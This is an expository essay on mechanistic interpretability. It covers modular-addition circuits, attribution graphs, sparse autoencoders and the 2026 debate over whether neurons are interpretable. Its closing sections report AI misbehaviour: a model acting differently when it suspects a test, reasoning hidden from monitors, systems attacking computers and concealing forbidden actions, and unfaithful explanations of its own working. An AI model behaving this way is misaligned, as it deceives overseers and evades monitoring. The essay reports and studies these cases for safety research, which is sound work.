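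Stein and Raidl use a test of foresight much like de Regt's, and experienced practitioners often fail it with their own training code. The evidence on starting points is somewhat weaker than the population formula suggests, because it comes from changing how a program draws all the weights. Stein and Raidl admit that calling this a small change is a matter of judgement. But their analysis shows that a short recipe can be easy to read and still have consequences nobody foresees, like the ten rules of the five-state busy beaver. They suspect that some of the opacity is permanent, because removing these features would change how networks learn.

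### Addition as rotation

One of the best-explained trained networks does simple arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, so the answer is 17. The network learned to do this from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, without being given a method.

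Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles, as a clock does. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the hour hand goes past the top and starts again. The network uses several such clocks. A clock with frequency k places the number a at k × a / 113 of a full turn. When k is 14, the number 50 lands at 700/113 turns. Dropping the six whole turns leaves 22/113 of a turn, or 70.1 degrees. The number 80 lands at 328.1 degrees. The two angles add up to 398.2 degrees, which is 38.2 degrees past a full turn, where 17 lands.

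The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as:

- cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

For 50 and 80, this is 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786, the cosine of 38.2 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between the answer's angle and the angle of the sum. The score is 1 if the two angles match.

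One frequency is not enough, because at k = 14 the wrong answer 25 lands only about 3 degrees away from 17 and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies. The table works these out for a few possible answers to 50 + 80, counting all five frequencies equally. (The real network gives some of them more weight than others.)

| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
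|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 33 does, so 17 wins easily.

Several measurements support this account. A formula with only the five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores over all inputs and answers. Of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer, 433 closely follow a simple formula with a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' outputs with the values from the formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the network answered just as accurately.

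They also used lesions, which researchers in this field call ablations. Unlike the lesions of the 6502, these tested a specific hypothesis. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. In another test, they deleted only the ten combinations of neuron outputs that carry the cosines and sines for the five frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

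The account also explained why the network soon got all its training examples right but only much later, and quite suddenly, began to get other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the change inside the network was gradual. The network memorised the examples during the first 1,400 passes through the training data. It then developed the rotation method until about pass 9,400, with little visible effect on new pairs. After that, the memorised answers faded, because the training program also kept pushing the weights towards zero and the rotation method needed smaller weights than memorisation did.

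This removes some of the learning opacity for one network, but only in retrospect. Nanda and colleagues had to know the final frequencies before they could look for them earlier in training, and they had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come. They also did much of the analysis by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still treats grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely. It also describes later work that explains grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. That theory correctly predicted that a network can also go back to memorising.

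### Other procedures for the same sums

A network with a slightly different design can learn to add in another way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59. In one network, they fixed the attention mechanism, which controls how much each input to a transformer contributes, so that it always weighted the two numbers equally. This network also placed numbers on circles, but it took the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

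A clock face shows why this works. The point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. Every pair that adds up to 4 on the clock has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the sum can be read from the line. Zhong and colleagues call this method the pizza, because the regions around the lines look like slices, and the rotation method the clock.

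The pizza method can't tell sums apart when the two numbers in each pair are opposite each other on a circle. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, but a different sum. If a network uses the pizza method, its score for the right answer should therefore fall as the two numbers approach opposite sides of a circle. In the clock method, the distance between them should make no difference. The scores did fall in the network with fixed attention. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network got only 33% of the sums right with that one circle but 91% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

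Someone who looked only at the final answers could not have told the two methods apart. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would say that the clock account of a pizza network is behaviourally faithful, because it gives the same outputs as the network, but not explanatorily faithful, because its steps don't match the network's.

Both accounts described what went into the middle layer and what came out, but nobody had explained how its neurons turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this step for the pizza algorithm in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. A midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, so the network has to double that angle. They showed that each neuron in effect calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Together the rectangles approximate the total area, which can be worked out exactly and depends on the doubled angle. They used this to calculate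 a limit on the layer's error from its weights, without running every pair of numbers, and found the same pattern in 150 other networks.

Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles with twice the frequency of the main ones, but thought these had little effect once training was finished. According to Yip and colleagues, the extra circles compensate for the pizza algorithm's weakness with numbers on opposite sides of a circle, because doubling the frequency brings those numbers close together. This is why some pizza networks' scores had looked more like a clock's.

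In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Dividing by 3 or by 5 sorts the whole numbers below 15 into groups by remainder, and only 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. Because 113 is prime, it has no exact groups like these, but each frequency creates approximate ones. In the sum above, a frequency of 14 barely separates 17 from 9, 25 and 33. Other frequencies put other answers close to 17, and only 17 fits all the frequencies well.

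This view also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this in both types of transformer and in simpler networks. Whether the clock and the pizza count as the same therefore depends on the level of description, as it does for the 8085 and the 6502, which corrected decimal sums in different ways. The shared method explains why a few frequencies are enough, but to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, a researcher still needs to know whether it uses the clock or the pizza.

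### Scoring an explanation

The addition networks raise the question of how much of a network an account explains. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) suggests measuring this by using the account to prove that the network is accurate. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy the number that receives the most attention.

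A proof that doesn't rely on an understanding of the network's method has to run the network on all 16,777,216 possible inputs. Someone who understands the method can group inputs and check far fewer cases, which makes the proof shorter, but the shorter proof may guarantee less.

| Type of proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
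| Check each part of the network separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of what the parts do | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The real accuracy is the same in every row. The guarantee drops because the account is only approximately true of the weights. The weights also contain small, noise-like irregularities, and a proof has to cover the worst possible combination of them, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. A good explanation should therefore give a short proof with a strong guarantee. Without one refinement, the shortest proof took about as many calculations but guaranteed an accuracy of only 34.9%.

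Under a related standard, ARC asks researchers to estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights instead of testing it on examples. It then measures, in bits, how surprising the facts they had to check were. For the trained ten-weight network, checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights counted as 14 bits. Comparing some pairs of coefficients added 4 bits, and finding that others were equal to within one part in 2,048 added about 22. The total of about 40 bits is plausibly close to what training needed to select those weights, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

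The networks in AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has studied three of them closely. All three find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | How much ARC can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | over 99.99% | All of it |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less all of it |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Some of the neurons |

In the largest of these three, ARC worked out what several of the sixteen neurons do. For example, one holds the largest number from the earlier part of the list. ARC extended this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it has 22 neurons, and most of them don't correspond to any in the trained network. ARC has challenged others to estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as random testing would, and says a method that did this for most of its larger networks would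 be a major breakthrough. Readers who tried soon found more patterns in the neurons' activity. ARC encouraged them but asked them to deduce patterns from the weights rather than only observe them.

The 432-weight network has less than a tenth as many weights as the 6502 has transistors. Comparing the two is not entirely fair, because ARC sets a stricter standard for explanations than people usually do. Nobody expects an engineer to account for the 6502 in bits of surprise, and an incomplete account of the network could still explain many of its answers. But the 6502's designers built it from parts with separate functions, such as adders and registers, whereas most of the neurons that ARC could not explain are strongly connected to many others.

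### Networks trained with few connections

Researchers can also train networks to be less tangled from the start. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes small language models trained with the vast majority of their weights fixed at zero. Each neuron has only a few dozen connections, whereas in an ordinary network it connects to every neuron in the next layer. The approach resembles restricting the search for an evolved circuit to forms that people can analyse.

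To find the parts responsible for a task, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed that task. One task was to finish a piece of text in the programming language Python, where a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit they found works as follows:

1. One internal channel records single quotation marks and another records double ones.
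2. Two neurons turn this into a signal that there is a quotation mark and a signal for which kind it is.
3. An attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string.
4. The model outputs a matching mark.

The circuit still did the task when OpenAI removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when OpenAI removed only the circuit's few connections. The circuit explains the model's output about as well as the rule about multiplying first explains the calculator's, and anyone can use it to predict that changing the opening mark will change the closing one.

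Harder tasks gave less complete results. To track a Python variable's data type, the model copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, and later copies the type from there to where the program uses the variable. OpenAI says its explanations of such behaviour are partial but still predict what the model does.

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. A larger model can have simpler circuits and also be more capable, but sparse models are inefficient to train and run. OpenAI's sparse models were far smaller than the leading models of the time, and much of what they compute remained unexplained. The company suggested either finding more efficient ways to train sparse models or extracting sparse circuits from ordinary ones, and said there was no guarantee that the approach would work for more capable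 systems.

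## Large language models

Sparse training is still too inefficient for commercial language models, so anyone who wants to explain their outputs has to study densely connected networks with billions of weights. A large language model is a transformer, like the networks that learned to add modulo 113. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is one of the smaller ones and makes a convenient example, because anyone can download its eight billion weights. It produces text as follows:

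1. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of 4,096 numbers for each token.
2. The lists pass through 32 layers. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then 14,336 neurons read each token's list and add new numbers to it.
3. After the last layer, the program uses the final token's list to calculate a score for each of 128,256 possible next tokens.
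4. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

The formula in the last step is:

- probability of a token = e<sup>score</sup> / (sum of e<sup>score</sup> over all tokens)

If only two tokens had a realistic chance and their scores were 5 and 3, the program would pick the first about 88% of the time. Each new token requires roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions, which would take a person about 500 years at one per second.

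### What developers know exactly

| What the developer has | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The chips and the code that runs on them | Nothing about the arithmetic, but the same chips and code can run any model |
| The architecture | What each neuron will do after training |
| The training data and procedure | Which texts led to a given ability or answer |
| Every weight | What procedures the weights carry out |
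| Every internal value in a run | Which of the values mattered to the output |

Someone can have all this information without having read it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which would take one person over 80,000 years to read without stopping. The complete record of a 500-token answer includes about 230 million neuron values, among other data. Knowledge of the chips is spread across several companies, as it is for any modern processor.

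The same prompt can lead to different texts even if the program always picks the most probable token. Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when a chip works from left to right and 101 when it adds the two small numbers first. On a shared server, the order can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. Engineers can fix or log the order, so a complete record remains possible.

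### Two claims about understanding, and Amodei's

Engineers know how large language models are built (the left-hand column of the table) well enough to make them faster and cheaper and to find bugs in their training. They know much less about why the models produce their outputs (the right-hand column). Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website where the company's interpretability team publishes its research, has called it a surprising fact about language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". People often shorten this to the claim that nobody understands the models at all, which is nearly right about their outputs but wrong about how they are built. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the team's March 2025 study of a commercial model, begins by saying that the mechanisms are mostly unknown. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the company's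 summary of that work, is a little more exact: "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Researchers do understand some of the mechanisms, including some in considerable detail.

The operations in a language model are only multiplication and addition, and other people conclude from this that we understand the models completely. By the same reasoning, anyone who could simulate the calculator's netlist would know why it gives 14, and mathematicians would know from Antihydra's four-line procedure whether it halts. Someone with all of Llama's weights can compute that the next token is "95", but must compute again to find out what a slightly different question would have produced.

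In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a passage reprinted in *Tracing Thought in Language Models* that outsiders are right to be concerned, because "this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". There are precedents, however. Chemists knew aspirin's structure and how to make it when Bayer began selling it in 1899, but John Vane did not show how it reduces pain until 1971. Similarly, Thompson never found out where his tone circuit got its timing signal.

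The developers of a language model can inspect every number in it and still lack the explanation, whereas pharmacologists lacked facts about the body and Thompson could not probe his circuit without disturbing it. The undecided busy beaver machines can also be fully inspected without being explained, but people don't use them for practical work. Amodei's statement is hard to defend if it means that people had never before built something they couldn't explain, but it is more plausible as a remark about how widely people use language models and for how many purposes.

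### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

One way to explain a network is to find out what each neuron responds to. In 2023, OpenAI used a language model to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in another model, a version of GPT-2, and scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that the predictions correlated well with the real activity (0.8 or higher) for more than 1,000 neurons but failed for the vast majority.

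Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A well-known example, in an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Suppose a layer has room for only two numbers and has to represent three concepts. It can give each concept a direction, 120 degrees apart:

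- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two numbers by that concept's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with 0. When only A is present, this gives 1 for A and 0 for B and C. When A and B are both present, the layer holds (0.5, 0.87), and the check gives about 0.5 for each of them and 0 for C. So the scheme works well if the concepts rarely occur together. But the first number changes whenever any of the three appears, so nobody could label it with one concept. A layer with thousands of numbers has room for a vast number of directions that barely interfere with each other. Anthropic studied this in September 2022 using networks small enough to analyse fully.

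A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list:

- activity ≈ f<sub>1</sub> × direction 1 + f<sub>2</sub> × direction 2 + …
- loss = (size of the error)<sup>2</sup> + λ × (f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + …)

The strengths f are never negative, and the second part of the loss pushes most of them to 0. The constant λ sets how strong this push is. A sparse autoencoder with a list of three features should recover A, B and C from the two-number layer, even though neither number stands for any of them.

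Anthropic used the method on a one-layer transformer in October 2023 and on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024. One feature from Claude 3 Sonnet was active for mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers set it to a high value, the model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions, so the feature affected the output. The method's drawback is that researchers study an approximation of the network, and what the approximation misses may matter.

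### From features to an attribution graph

A list of features doesn't say how they combine to give a particular output. For that purpose, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others during one prompt. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are the steps:

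1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the neurons compute from their inputs. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to every later one. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the neurons.
3. For the prompt in question, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as fixed error terms, and hold the attention pattern at its original values. The copy now gives exactly the original output.
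4. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to every later feature and to the output.
5. Remove the features and connections that had little effect.
6. Group similar features and label the groups by hand.

The corrections in the third step make a large difference. Without them, the best transcoder for a small 18-layer model produced the same most likely token as the model itself in only half of the test cases, though the test excluded tokens that the model predicted easily.

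Once attention is fixed, a contribution is a simple product:

- influence of feature s on feature t = activity of s × connection weight from s to t

If one feature has an activity of 4 and connects to a later feature with a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to the later feature's input. Another with an activity of 3 and a weight of −0.2 subtracts 0.6, leaving 1.4. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. Pruning typically removes nine in ten features and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections can still remain.

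Fixing attention also limits the graph, which shows what information moved from one word to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model completing the acronym NDAG for the invented name National Digital Analytics Group. The graph traces "DAG" back to the last three words but shows hardly any influence from "National", perhaps because that word mainly affected where attention went. In July 2025 the team described a way to add some of the missing information.

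A copy that matches the original's output may still compute it differently, as the clock and pizza networks did. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph had a group of Texas features between Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. Ameisen and colleagues report that such experiments generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations.

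### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

To add 36 and 59 on paper, a person adds 6 and 9, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds the tens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how a language model given the prompt "calc: 36+59=" instead uses two paths that work at the same time.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features represent the inputs loosely, as near 36 and near 60, and lead to features for a total of around 92. The other path deals only with the last digits. It has features that are active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which the researchers compare to entries in a memorised addition table. These lead to features for a total that ends in 5. The two paths then combine, without any step that carries a 1, to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would have led to the same answer.

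To find out what a feature was for, the researchers plotted its activity on a grid of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for one input appears as a stripe across the grid, a feature for the total as a diagonal, and a last-digit feature as a pattern that repeats every ten squares. These plots are tuning curves, like the ones that were misleading on the 6502, but here the graph had already connected the features to the output, and interventions could check the connection. If the account is right, suppressing the last-digit features should make the final 5 wrong but leave the answer in roughly the right range, while suppressing the estimate should keep the 5 but move the answer out of that range.

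This explanation also passes some of the tests that the calculator's rule passed. It is much shorter than a complete record, and anyone who knows it can predict without running the model that replacing 59 with 58 will change the last-digit path (6 and 8 give 4) and hardly affect the estimate, so the answer will be 94. But it doesn't explain how the estimate comes to be good enough, and if the model got a sum wrong, a researcher would need the actual features to tell which path had failed.

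When someone asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described using the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph contained no sign of this method. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to learn its own way of doing them during training. In another case from the study, the model was given a difficult calculation and a user's suggested answer. It wrote out plausible working, but the graph indicated that it had started from the suggested answer and worked backwards.

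The text a model writes becomes part of its input, so steps written before an answer can affect that answer. An explanation written afterward can't have caused it. To rely on that explanation, a person would need the kind of evidence the schoolteacher needs about the calculator.

The researchers say that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the published cases are successes, and that even these capture only part of what the model did. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced a public version in May, says that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output.

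### Work from 2026

Reading a graph by hand is slow, so some newer work automates it. *ADAG* (2026) automatically groups and describes the parts of a graph, and tests this on questions like the one about Dallas. Researchers had already found very similar two-step circuits in Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B, which go from the city to the state and then from the state to its capital. Two companies trained these models separately, so the procedure is probably not peculiar to one of them.

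*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) extended the graphs to longer texts by using features that describe a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. Operators usually give a commercial model a page or more of standing instructions, called a system prompt, and may want to know which instruction led to a reply. The paper tested a system prompt of twelve separate instructions with eight questions, each aimed at one instruction. For example, "What is 347 multiplied by 28?" was meant to trigger an instruction to solve maths problems step by step. In all eight cases, the targeted instruction had a larger share of the influence than it did with a neutral question. The prompt was artificial and its instructions did not overlap, so real instructions may be harder to separate.

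In 2026, Anthropic also introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each internal value changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts and uses the average to translate a layer's activity into words. For the Dallas question, it would ideally show "Texas" in the middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add mostly noise to the average, and described a version that sorts the activity into clusters and largely discards the bad clusters. This version revealed intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. A lens is far simpler than an attribution graph, but it doesn't show whether the output depended on the concepts it finds in a layer.

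A further group of studies goes back to single neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and looked for neurons that repeatedly influenced the output together. One group consists of six neurons in six layers, which raise the probability of words starting with a vowel after "an". The researchers removed the six, and in a separate test kept them, along with four neurons that are always active, and removed everything else that the neurons in those layers compute. They measured the change in the model's predictions by the KL divergence:

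- KL = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p is a token's original probability and q its new one, so identical predictions give 0. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, and keeping only the ten gave 0.053. If the model had originally been certain of one word, 4.99 would mean that the word's probability had dropped to about 0.7%, and 0.053 would mean that it was still about 95%. The six neurons were therefore necessary and nearly sufficient. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that 28 neurons in one layer of the same model implement addition in base 10.

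### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

These results count against the view that single neurons are unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that superposition was largely the wrong explanation. Cammarata had helped to establish the older view in 2019, when he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they thought it was stored there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neurons use that combination, and that he knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

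That circuit came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. When researchers first studied it, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to weak tools and to faults in the architecture that overloaded the later layers. He retrained the network on the same data and at the same size, with improvements that designers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will instead pack more unrelated concepts together.

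For language models, the evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata counts these "poles" separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of them have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In the earlier OpenAI project on GPT-2, which he started, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most lenient measure.

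Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. The first and last look unrelated to someone who sees only the finished neuron. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says Cammarata thinks the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both have in common.

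The essay calls all this a working hypothesis. It also concedes that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as "one thing".

Evidence from other groups is mixed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that, for many of the features researchers had extracted with transcoders, the activity of a single neuron nearly always predicts whether the feature is active. Researchers may often not have needed a second network to find these features. But *DUNE* (2026) reports that one neuron in a small Gemma model from Google responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, and another responds to passages on chemistry, biology and software. Cammarata would expect small models to have broad neurons, and science and software may be one broad subject, but it is harder to see what mathematical notation and everyday prose have in common.

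### Replies from Potts, Hilton and Nanda

MIT Technology Review gathered three sceptical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. His criticism fits the figures for language models, which Cammarata himself calls preliminary, better than it fits the InceptionV1 experiment, which changed the architecture while holding size and data fixed. Neel Nanda, who led the work on addition modulo 113 and is now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability.

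Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose main job someone can state. Hilton's organisation wants an explanation from which one can work out how a network behaves, and it has not yet produced one for its own network of 432 weights. A single neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 weights, which a label such as "the Titanic" would have to summarise.

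Cammarata accepts that some readers took his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. In November, his colleague Curt Tigges and others at Goodfire published a companion paper, "Neurons as an Interpretable Basis". They tested a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small network called a router chooses a few groups of neurons, the experts, for each token. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8%, raised the model's loss by just 2.9%.

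inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. As models get larger, the share of neurons they need for each token falls, in the Gemma 3 family from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rises.

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
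| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The post also notes that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out a shared expert that is active for every token. Including that expert raises the share to about 18% under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router having already sorted the tokens. None of these analyses tests whether each neuron has only one job, and a study of the 90% figure is still to come.

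### Whether labels explain outputs

If each of Qwen3-32B's roughly 1.6 million neurons had a correct ten-word label, the list would run to about 16 million words. It would be like a list of the 6502's registers and flags, which is very useful but doesn't explain why the accumulator holds 14. If a single token really depended on 286,000 neurons, reciting their labels would not explain it either. But the Gemma figure of 286,000 is the number of neurons needed to preserve nearly everything in the prediction. One aspect of an output may depend on far fewer, as the vowel after "an" depends on six.

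A label can also miss what a neuron does, because people usually choose it by looking at the text that activates the neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and seemed to have some unrelated functions as well. In many of those cases it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come, which the labelling tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. The activating text also does not show how the neuron affects later layers, which can be found only by following its connections or changing its activity.

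testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire papers but compares them with the field's original purpose, which was to explain harmful behaviour and to foresee it in new situations. A label that fits a neuron's activity on ordinary web pages may not fit when someone is trying to trick the model. The same is true of an attribution graph, which describes a single prompt. Haiku's two paths explain 36 + 59, and the plots over 10,000 sums are the evidence that they explain others too.

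Labels still help. The hardware engineers who recovered designs from unknown netlists worked much faster once they had identified the registers. If neurons turn out to be good units, researchers can trace circuits in the network itself without worrying about what a transcoder has left out. Transluce, another research group, had already shown in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful to the model.

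### Full understanding or useful tools

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a network they should try to explain. The older aim was to reverse-engineer all of it, as Karadağ's hardware analysts would like to do with a chip. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from this aim. They now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, use whatever method works, and measure progress by experiment. Part of the background was the team's disappointing finding earlier that year that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests.

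In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives an example that influenced the pivot. While testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour, Anthropic saw that the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, which raised the question of whether it behaved well only for that reason. Researchers found internal directions connected with the idea of a test, and when they suppressed them and reran the scenarios, misbehaviour rose in some cases. They learned something important about why the model behaved as it did without needing a full account of how it worked.

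Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the sparse models, defended the older aim the same month in a post called "An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability". He argued that the field had made real progress towards circuits that are both simpler and more faithful, and counted the sparse models as part of that progress. There is also a practical argument for the older aim, since only a fairly complete account could show that nothing important had been missed. A partial tool finds the kind of thing it was built to find, and Anthropic's researchers could suppress the idea of a test because it had appeared in the model's output.

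A year after DeepMind, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed mainly to understand models' mechanisms fully by breaking models into parts, but over the past year had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting bad intentions that a model does not write down and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, while continuing some basic research on how models reason and generalise.

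One reason to study why models produce their outputs concerns the reasoning they write before answering, which developers check for signs of trouble. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, which means explaining a particular output. Lindsey adds that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so a model may behave well in the situations its developers trained it on and badly in others.

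Much of the disagreement depends on how much work a full account would take. Lillicrap and Kording argue that a trained network has no compact description. If they are right, a full account may be impossible and researchers may have only partial tools. In Cammarata's view, much of the work consists of labelling and tracing existing parts, and he proposes that AI agents run the experiments in large numbers. Pragmatic researchers can use such results without waiting to find out whether they lead to a full account. But they can only test a monitor for hidden intentions on cases where they already know the answer, and someone has to create those cases, for instance by deliberately training a model to misbehave.
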